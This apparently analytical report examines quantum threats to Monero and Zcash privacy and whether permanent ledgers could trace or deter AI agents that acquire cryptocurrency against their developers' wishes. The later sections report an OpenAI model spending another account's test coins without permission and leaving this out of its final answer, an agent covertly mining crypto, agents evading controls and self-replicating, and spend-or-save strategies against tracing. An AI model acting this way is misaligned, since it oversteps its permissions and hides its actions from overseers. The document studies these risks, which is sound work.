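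Babbush and colleagues calculate that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break one key in 18 to 23 minutes. They assume superconducting qubits that each connect to four neighbours, an error in about one operation per thousand, and control electronics that react within ten microseconds. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105 qubits. Google has demonstrated similar error rates on its processors, but nobody knows whether they would hold in a machine thousands of times larger.

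The researchers kept their circuits secret to avoid helping attackers. They published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing why. It shows that they have a circuit of the stated size that performed the main step correctly on 9,000 random inputs. The proof supports the counts of logical qubits and gates, but not the forecast of how many physical qubits a real machine would need.

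None of this shows when a code-breaking machine will exist. Mascelli and Rodden cite a 2024 survey in which one in three experts expected one before 2032. Those experts answered before the 2026 estimates came out.

Speed matters less to a tracer than to some thieves. A thief intercepting a Bitcoin payment has to break its key before the payment enters a block, usually within about ten minutes. Someone investigating a ten-year-old payment can wait a week, so they could use a much slower type of quantum computer. The tracer's workload depends more on how many keys they have to break.

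### Monero: the ledger alone would be enough

Monero's rings of decoys depend on the discrete logarithm problem being hard to solve. When a coin is spent, the wallet calculates a unique tag from its private key. An attacker with a quantum computer could derive the private key of each coin in a ring from its public key, calculate the tag each coin would have produced, and identify the spent coin by matching its tag to the one on the ledger.

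The attacker would need no off-chain record for this. A ring of 16 coins would take at most 15 broken keys, because if none of those match, the last coin must be the real one. At 18 minutes a key, that is four and a half hours. An attacker could follow a coin back through three such spends in under 14 hours and be certain of the result, whereas Rucknium's method offers only guesses. (Monero uses a different curve, but of similar size.)

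At that rate, one machine would need roughly 3,400 years to read the whole ledger, which holds about 100 million coins. Several machines, or methods that share work between keys, would shorten this, but the first attacks would probably target particular payments.

A solved ring shows which earlier payment supplied the coin, but not whose wallet received that payment. Every Monero payment goes to a new one-time address, which the sender's software calculates from the recipient's permanent wallet address and a random number. The wallet address doesn't appear on the ledger, but someone might get it from an exchange's withdrawal records or a donation page. With a new code-breaking method, they could then break the keys it contains and find the wallet's past payments.

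Monero's ledger stores each amount in two forms, a commitment and an encrypted copy for the recipient. The commitment is a sealed value that lets the network check that no one has created money. In a simplified version, the sender adds a secret random number to seven times the amount and publishes the total. If the total is 50, the amount could be 1 with a secret of 43, or 5 with a secret of 15. Monero does the same with points on a curve, so even unlimited computing power could not extract the amount from the commitment. However, a future code-breaker who knew the recipient's wallet address could decrypt the encrypted copy.

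The same commitment is vulnerable to forgery. In the simplified version, a cheat who knows the multiplier is seven can commit to 1 coin and later claim it was 5. In Monero, the multiplier is a discrete logarithm that nobody is supposed to know. Someone with a quantum computer could calculate it and create counterfeit coins, but still couldn't read the amounts in old commitments.

Monero's planned full-chain proofs would remove the weakness in the rings, because the proofs themselves reveal nothing about which coin was spent. jeffro256 writes in *Post-quantum Turnstile Design for Carrot/FCMP++ Enotes* that the upgrade addresses most of the privacy risk that quantum computers pose on the ledger, but not the risk of forgery.

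Coins received before the upgrade will probably remain exposed even if their owners spend them afterwards. The network has to accept the same tag for an old coin under both sets of rules, or its owner could spend it twice. An attacker could break an old coin's key, calculate the coin's tag and search the later ledger for that tag.

### Zcash: the attacker needs an address

Zcash's shielded payments would reveal less. The sender encrypts the amount and a short memo with a symmetric cipher that resists quantum attack, but the way the two sides agree on the cipher's key is vulnerable. The sender combines the recipient's address with a one-time secret and publishes the matching one-time public key on the ledger. Babbush and colleagues explain that an attacker who knows the address could derive the recipient's viewing key from it, then combine it with the one-time public key to decrypt the payment.

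An attacker who broke one wallet's viewing key could read all the payments sent to that wallet's address. They could also tell whether two addresses belong to the same wallet, which Zcash normally hides. But they would not get the key needed to spend the coins.

Without an address, the attacker would have to guess a key, which would take about 2<sup>127</sup> steps even with Grover's algorithm. *Orchard Quantum Recoverability* (Hopwood and Grigg, 2025), a proposed change to Zcash, likewise claims lasting privacy only against attackers who don't know the addresses involved.

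That condition may not hold for long. A contributor to the Zcash forum argues in *Long term privacy* that people send each other addresses over connections that a quantum computer could also decrypt, so anyone who had stored the traffic could recover the addresses. The contributor adds that the attacker would still learn only the amounts and memos of incoming payments. A memo might contain a name, but the decrypted payment doesn't otherwise identify the sender or show when the recipient spent the money.

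| Protection | What it rests on | What the attacker must also know | What the attacker would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monero's rings | Discrete logarithm | Nothing | Which coin was spent |
| Monero's one-time addresses | Discrete logarithm | The wallet's address | Payments the wallet received |
| Monero's encrypted amounts | A key that rests on the discrete logarithm | The wallet's address | Amounts received |
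| Zcash's encrypted payments | Symmetric cipher, with a key that rests on the discrete logarithm | The recipient's address | Amounts and memos |
| The link between receiving and spending a Zcash coin | Zero-knowledge proof and a hash with a secret key | A secret from the recipient's wallet | When the recipient spent the coin |

A quantum computer would expose much of Monero's old transaction graph from the ledger alone. For shielded Zcash payments, it would mostly add to information an investigator already had.

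### What migration can still change

Much of the work on quantum-resistant cryptocurrency concerns signatures, which protect coins from theft. Babbush and colleagues report that the Quantum Resistant Ledger has used quantum-resistant signatures since 2018 and that Algorand processed its first transaction secured by them in 2025. Lopp's *Quantum Attack Game Theory* describes the response to the published Bitcoin proposal BIP-361 as mostly about what would happen if an attacker took the vulnerable coins and sold them. New signatures would make no difference to tracing on an open ledger, because they hide nothing.

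Zcash's new shielded pool, Ironwood, opened on 28 July 2026, and the old Orchard pool now allows only withdrawals, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026). Coins in Ironwood have a format that should let owners recover them if Zcash ever has to shut down its present cryptography. But according to Zcash's *Quantum Recoverability*, Ironwood keeps Orchard's method of encrypting payments. A future quantum attacker who learns the recipient's address could therefore still decrypt a payment made there today.

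Developers of both privacy coins hope to close this gap. Bitfinex's *How is Zcash Mitigating the Risks of Quantum Computing?* describes a Zcash project called Tachyon that would keep decryptable payment data off the ledger. For Monero, tevador's *Jamtis* proposes a new type of address, about 400 characters long, that would keep payments unreadable even if an attacker knew the address and could break elliptic-curve cryptography. QRIndex's *Monero XMR* (2026) found no quantum-resistant way to authorise spending on Monero's live network at the end of May. None of these plans can re-encrypt old payments in the copies of the ledger that people already hold.

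Holders can also give tracers new evidence when they move their coins to a safer format. Someone who combines coins from several old Bitcoin addresses in one transaction links those addresses, and the same kind of link exposed Zhong. In Zcash, amounts become visible when coins move between pools, so tracers may be able to use the round-trip matching that researchers applied to earlier withdrawals.

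The Monero design by jeffro256 would reveal much more. It is an emergency route for moving coins after quantum computers have made the current proofs unsafe. The December 2025 draft requires the owner to publish which coin is moving, its amount and a public key for the whole account. Anyone could then group all the coins that the account had moved. The route would accept only coins received in the new format by a new type of account, so the owners of older coins would have to move them beforehand.

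Quantum-resistant cryptography could fail too. In 2022, an attack run on an ordinary computer broke SIKE, an encryption scheme that had reached the fourth round of the US government's selection process for quantum-resistant standards. If a privacy coin had used SIKE to encrypt payments, anyone with a copy of the ledger could have started reading past payments that year.

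## What late tracing implies for funds an AI moves today

The holders in the earlier cases were all people or companies. But an AI agent, meaning software that uses a language model to choose and carry out its own steps towards a goal, can also create an address and keep the private key. It doesn't need a passport or a bank account to do so. If an agent used this ability to gather money against its developers' wishes, the public ledger would record its payments, and some later investigator might find them. Whether that prospect limits what such an AI could do depends on four premises:

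1. The record of the AI's payments will still be readable years from now.
2. Later methods or records will link its addresses to it.
3. The link will lead to something that people can act on.
4. Acting years later will still matter.

The argument depends on all four premises being true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it were, the chance that all four were true would be 41%.

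A permanent ledger could constrain an AI in two ways. It might deter an AI that expected discovery from taking the money. If the AI took the money anyway, people might later use the ledger to recover what was left or stop whatever the money was paying for. This doesn't depend on what the AI expects, so it could work even if deterrence fails.

### Marino and Juels on agents with cryptocurrency

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, start from the opposite worry, that public ledgers would make a harmful agent harder to stop. Their position paper offers reasons and examples rather than experiments. In its main example, an operator tells an agent to increase its coins however it sees fit. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, a program stored on the ledger that can hold coins and pay them out automatically.

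They describe three dangers. Autonomy means that no bank can halt or reverse the payments, and that the scheme can keep attracting victims after someone shuts the agent down. Anonymity means that an address doesn't even show whether a person or a program controls it. Automaticity means that a smart contract pays as soon as someone meets its conditions, so strangers can work for an agent without trusting it. These strangers may include honest sellers of computing power who don't know that their customer is an AI.

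Marino and Juels also argue that developers should treat the ability to use cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in itself, because an agent with coins can buy so many things. For example, it can buy computing power to run copies of itself. Evaluators who test whether a model could replicate this way already check whether it can set up a Bitcoin wallet.

The ledger's permanence thus counts as a danger in their paper and as a safeguard in the four-premise argument. It can be both, because a ledger that nobody can rewrite preserves the evidence of a theft and also prevents anyone from undoing it. The disagreement is about how much it helps to understand a payment years after the last chance to stop it.

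They concede that authorities can sometimes exert control where coins are exchanged for ordinary money or goods, that the public ledger can expose a holder, and that some issuers can freeze their own coins. But they expect that agents could learn to avoid such controls, as some people do. Most of their proposed defences would work before or during the harm, without relying on a trace made years later. These include testing agents before release, limiting how much an agent can spend, requiring a human signature on its payments, and monitoring the addresses of known agents.

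### What agents have done with coins so far

The best-documented case involved coins with no monetary value. On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model updating a cryptocurrency trading app needed to deploy smart contracts on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. Deployment requires a fee in test coins, and the model had none. According to Qazinform's *OpenAI agent used someone else’s crypto wallet to deploy contracts*, it first tried services that hand out free test coins. When that failed, it searched for accounts created from publicly known recovery phrases, checked 362 addresses and found one with enough coins. It derived the account's private key and paid the fee from the account without the owner's permission.

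Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the model's written reasoning from OpenAI's report. The reasoning included the question of whether taking the coins was ethical and the conclusion that it was acceptable because they were worthless and "effectively abandoned". The model's final answer did not mention the episode. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s agent ran out of crypto while completing a task* reports that OpenAI discovered it three months later, on 25 September, while reviewing older model activity.

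OpenAI found the payment late, by monitoring its own models rather than tracing coins. CoinGape's *Sam Altman’s OpenAI Reveals Its AI Agent Stole Funds* says that ledger records confirmed the payment and the fee. To someone who had only the ledger, the transaction would have looked like the account's owner deploying a contract. Anyone could have signed it because the recovery phrase was public, and LuBian's weak keys present the same difficulty. The ledger could confirm when the payment happened, but OpenAI needed its own records to show that an AI had made it, and why.

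The same is true of the trading agent AIXBT's loss of about 55.5 ether, then worth around $100,000. Marino and Juels attribute the loss to an attacker who fed the agent malicious commands. But Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* reports that someone affiliated with the project blamed a hacker who got into a control dashboard and queued two malicious replies. The agent's own account posted that it lost only 30 ether. Anyone can check the amount on the ledger, but the transfer would look the same whether the hacker tricked the agent or bypassed it through the dashboard.

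Marino and Juels mention two other incidents. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. This comes closest to an AI acquiring money against its developers' wishes, but Marino and Juels don't say whether the agent earned any coins or where they went. In the other incident, an agent called Lobstar Wilde was supposed to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000 by mistake.

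None of the four is a solid example of an AI keeping valuable coins against its developers' wishes, and none of the accounts describes investigators discovering an AI's role from the ledger. Any estimate of how well late tracing would work against an AI therefore has to start from cases involving human thieves.

### Which records of an AI would last

An AI's payments on Bitcoin will almost certainly be readable in ten years, while some payments on Ethereum's rollups may not be. The records that would show an AI's involvement are less likely to survive than the payment records on either system. They might include a log of its instructions, its written reasoning and the commands it ran.

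OpenAI still had enough of this material after three months. An investigator in 2036 would need a company to have kept it for ten years, and the company would have it only if the AI had run on systems the company monitored. If the AI had moved to rented servers, the developer's logs might end on the day it left. The first premise is therefore strong for the payments but much weaker for the records needed to explain them.

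### AI agents that follow coins

Investigators can use AI agents too. Stolen coins may pass through thousands of addresses, and investigators have to decide which branches to follow. In 2026, several groups began measuring how well agents make these decisions.

*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could retrace 24 cryptocurrency crimes from 2018 to 2025. For each case, the agent received an average of 14 known transfers and could look up others in a collection of 5.05 million. It chose which addresses to examine and when to stop, then submitted a list of the transfers it judged to be part of the case. The researchers compared the list with labels from two earlier studies.

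With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, an average of 81% of the transfers on the agent's list matched the labels, and the list contained 60% of the labelled transfers. These averages conceal large differences between cases:

| Case | Labelled transfers | Share of the agent's list that matched | Share of labelled transfers on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan Forged | 1,090 | 100% | 65% |
| Bitpoint | 52 | 8% | 94% |
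| Bybit | 199,518 | 94% | 1% |
| Upbit | 431,719 | 85% | 0.4% |

In the three largest cases, the agent's answers were mostly right but covered less than 2% of the labelled transfers, because it stopped with most branches unexamined. In Bitpoint, it found nearly all the labelled transfers but added hundreds that the earlier researchers hadn't labelled. Some of those could be real links that the researchers missed, since the labels are other analysts' work, not confirmed facts. The agent also ran only once on each case, so a second run might have produced different results.

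In *ABF-Bench*, Yu, Geng and Knottenbelt (2026) used a stricter check. Their agents had to cite the ledger records behind every movement of coins they reported, and a program verified each citation. All the tasks came from one crime, the February 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit. The researchers also tested a simple program that follows every branch in a fixed order without making judgements about the case.

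The simple program found 88% of the links. The best agent, which the researchers designed for this work, found 75%. OpenAI's Codex, using the same language model, found 47%. Anthropic's Claude Code scored 10%, mainly because it cited records it never looked up. Most of its citations did support its claims, and it would have scored 54% if the researchers had counted them. However, an investigator can't present evidence that nobody has read. All the agents stopped early, and the best one used less than half its permitted look-ups.

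The agents did better at recognising when coins had reached an exchange or similar service that the task hadn't identified. The best agent stopped at 89% of the unidentified services it inspected. The simple program stopped at none and kept following the coins after the service had moved them on. For a late trace, recognising a service may be more useful than following a few extra links, because the service may have a customer file.

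An agent might do worse on an obscure theft than on a famous one. Yu and colleagues removed the names of Bybit and the suspected hackers from the tasks, yet Claude Code named the incident in 21 of the 31 transcripts they checked. It may have drawn on published accounts of the case in its training data. The results also come from older models than the one in AMLBench, so later agents may do as well as the simple program.

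Neither test required an agent to name the owner of an address, so the tests support the part of the second premise about following coins but not the part about attributing an address to a particular AI. Mistakes in following coins can still group unrelated holders together.

### Language models that identify people

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can identify the people behind anonymous online accounts, though not ledger addresses. The test covered 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose real names were known because they had linked their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost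 between $1 and $4.

These users chose to publish their identities, so they probably wrote less cautiously than someone in hiding. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. In a more realistic test, they used interview transcripts that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some personal details. The agent appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists, but the researchers had to judge the matches themselves.

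Protos' *AI agents want to identify your crypto wallet using social media* calls the implications for cryptocurrency obvious, but notes that the study by Lermen and colleagues didn't focus on wallets. The study's method would most likely matter for someone who once posted a wallet address under a nickname. The ledger can link a payment to that address, the post links the address to the nickname, and a language model might then link the nickname to a real name. Each step can go wrong, and the study tested only the last.

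The method works because people write about their jobs, home towns and hobbies for years. An AI's human operator may have done so, but the AI may have no such history. If no person controls an address, every name the model outputs as its controller is wrong, and an innocent person could come under suspicion for an AI's payments.

A later study started with people whose names were known. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026) describes the study, which researchers from ETH Zurich, Cedar Research and the AI evaluation group METR released on 1 December. In one comparison, $16 of AI work matched the results of nearly $300 of professional investigators' work. The researchers also had agents compile files on about 140 volunteers. The 89 who read their own files in full rated the files' accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average.

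Low cost could matter more to late tracing than any new skill. At those prices, looking into 1,000 people connected with an old theft would cost about $16,000 instead of $300,000. An agency that could never have justified spending $300,000 might spend $16,000, even ten years after the payments were made. The savings would mostly help the agency find people, including anyone who had operated an AI or sold it something.

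### What a trace can reach when no person owns the coins

Suppose that in 2032 an investigator establishes that an AI controlled a certain address in 2026. There is no owner to search or bargain with, as there was in the three big seizures. A trace could still lead to four other things:

| What the trace reaches | What people could do | What may have changed after several years |
|---|---|---|
| The person or company running the AI | Question them, read the AI's logs, shut it down | The operator may have deleted the logs or retired the AI |
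| A seller of computing power | Request customer records, switch off the servers | The customer may have left and the records may be gone |
| An exchange account | Identify the named customer, freeze the balance | The account may be empty or in a borrowed name |
| An unspent balance | Freeze it if the coin has an issuer, or find the private key | The only copy of the key may have disappeared |

The operator is the most useful person for investigators to find. In the pyramid scheme example, he told the agent to make money however it saw fit. Even if he never intended a fraud, investigators could question him, and he might be able to switch the agent off. But Marino and Juels warn that there may be no way to identify or disable an agent that runs on a decentralised network.

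An AI also has to run on somebody's hardware. If it rents servers with its own coins, the ledger records a payment to the seller. The seller may not have known that the customer was an AI, but could still have the customer's contact details and internet addresses, much as a cloud company's records showed that Lichtenstein was leasing an internet address. The seller can cut the AI off while it is still a customer. If the payment is traced after the AI has moved elsewhere, investigators get a lead, but the seller can no longer stop the AI.

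An AI has no passport, so an exchange that checks identities should have a human name on file. The name might belong to the operator, someone the AI paid, or a stranger, as in the Bitfinex case.

The unspent balance is the only one of the four that exists on the ledger. If the coins are bitcoin, the private key might be in a file on a server that investigators could seize. If somebody deleted the AI and its files before anyone copied the key, neither the AI nor its victims could recover the money.

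Legal action is sometimes possible even when nobody knows who holds the funds. *Binance Wins US$6.5B Freeze in Abu Dhabi* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that after hackers robbed the exchange Binance in October 2026, a court in Abu Dhabi granted it a worldwide freezing order against "unknown persons". Binance planned to send its partners a list of 26,000 addresses that held stolen assets, since some exchanges and issuers return funds only when a court has made an order. A court might also grant a freezing order when the unknown holder is an AI, though the Binance order doesn't establish that, and someone would still have to show that the coins were stolen.

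### How quickly others froze Binance's coins

The Binance theft also shows how much can happen before anyone needs a late trace. On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion, most of it in roughly 20 minutes. According to The Korea Times' *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist* (2026), Binance said the hackers' software deleted traces of its activity, which made the breach harder to investigate. The software couldn't delete the transfers from the public ledgers, so tracing firms and other companies could see where the coins were.

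A large part of the money was in stablecoins, which are tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. Their issuers can usually block coins at a particular address. Tether froze nearly $1.57 billion and Circle more than $800 million. TRM Labs put the total for four issuers at about $2.67 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*. The security council of Arbitrum, a rollup, froze another 8,426 ether and some of Arbitrum's own tokens, which brought the total to roughly $2.7 billion.

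The frozen total reached that level within about a day and was still "more than $2.7 billion" two weeks later, on 12 November, according to the Associated Press (2026), or about 43% of the stolen money. By then, US prosecutors had obtained court authority to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the frozen assets. Just after the theft, TRM Labs estimated that the attacker still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer to freeze them.

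The issuers needed a victim who had noticed the theft, a list of addresses and the technical power to block coins. They didn't have to know who the hackers were. Late tracing is slower, but it can reveal who was responsible and uncover thefts that nobody reported at the time.

An AI that robbed a large exchange would probably set off the same alarm. If it mined coins on its employer's computers or earned them through trading, there might be no victim to report it, and the payments would look like anyone else's. But if the AI had kept its earnings in stablecoins, an issuer could still freeze them after a trace in 2032, however old the payments were, as long as the balance was still there.

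### Spending at once or saving

How much a late trace can recover depends on how long the AI keeps its coins. Suppose an AI gains some coins and has a constant 10% chance each year of someone identifying its addresses. Its chance of escaping identification for six years is 0.9^6, or about 53%, so its chance of being identified in that time is about 47%. The chance of identification within the first month is only about 0.9%.

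Suppose also that whoever identifies the AI can immediately take everything it hasn't spent. The average loss then depends on how fast it spends:

| What the AI does with its 100 coins | Average loss over six years |
|---|---|
| Spends everything after one month | 0.9 coins |
| Spends the same amount every month for six years | About 26 coins |
| Keeps everything for six years | 47 coins |

If investigators could take the coins in only half the cases where they identified the AI, each loss would halve. The holders in the three big seizures had left most of their coins unspent, but an AI that wants coins to buy computing power this month has no reason to hold them.

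Even the saver might think the risk worthwhile. With a 10% chance of losing everything each year, it would break even on average if the coins' price rose by about 11% a year. An AI that expected a larger rise could do better by saving than spending, despite the tracing.

Late identification may also let a seller cancel part of what the money bought. If the AI had paid for a year of computing power and investigators found the seller in the third month, the seller could cancel the remaining nine months. If they found the seller in the sixth year, the AI would already have used it all. If the AI had used the computing power to copy itself or break into other systems, the effects could persist even after investigators traced the payment.

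The 10% rate is made up for this example. Nobody has published a count of old thefts from which to calculate a real rate, and the rate is unlikely to be constant. It could fall as exchanges delete customer files and investigators move on to newer cases, or rise as AI tools make old cases cheaper to reopen. It could also stay close to zero for years and then jump, as it did for Zhong.

The risk would also vary between AIs. Suppose that half of them had a 20% chance of identification each year and the other half had none. The average in the first year would again be 10%. But after six years investigators would have identified only 37% of the group instead of 47%, and the share could never exceed half.

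The AI's own behaviour also affects the rate. A payment gives the seller a reason to keep a record, while coins left at one address add nothing to the ledger. An AI that spends its coins immediately may therefore be easier to identify than one that saves them, but less will be left to recover.

### Whether the threat would deter an AI

One objection to relying on deterrence is that it assumes the AI plans years ahead and has something to lose. A human thief may fear prison, or losing his house and family, even after he has spent the money. An AI working on a task that ends this afternoon may have no stake in what an investigator discovers in 2032. By then its developers may have retired it for unrelated reasons.

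The threat of late identification deters an AI more if the AI is patient. Suppose that identification leads to a penalty other than the loss of coins, such as permanent shutdown, and that the chance of it is again 10% a year. An AI that gives an outcome 5% less weight for each year of delay would treat this threat as equivalent to about 66% of an immediate, certain shutdown. If it halved the weight for each year, the figure would be 9%. The threat would not deter an AI that gave no weight to anything after today or was indifferent to being shut down.

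The OpenAI model on Sepolia seems to fit the objection. It took the coins to finish a coding task, and the reasoning that Protos quotes covers whether the coins had value and whether anyone still wanted them, but not whether someone might trace the payment. This is weak evidence about more serious cases, because the coins were worthless and Protos quotes only extracts.

The objection is weaker for an AI that pursues a goal over many years. Marino and Juels point out that money is useful for almost any goal, so an AI might gather it without an immediate use for it. Such an AI would need its coins later and would have to be still running to use them, so it would have the long horizon and the stake that deterrence requires. Late tracing would discourage patient saving far more than quick spending. That could still be useful, because an AI that couldn't safely save would find it harder to pay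 for anything that costs more than it can earn in a few weeks.

Deterrence also requires the AI to know that investigators can trace payments years later. Many language models probably know this, since people have written a great deal about the famous cases and Claude Code could name the Bybit theft even with the names removed. But the tracing benchmarks tested agents only as investigators, so they don't show whether an agent that knows how investigators traced earlier thefts would act differently when it could take coins itself.
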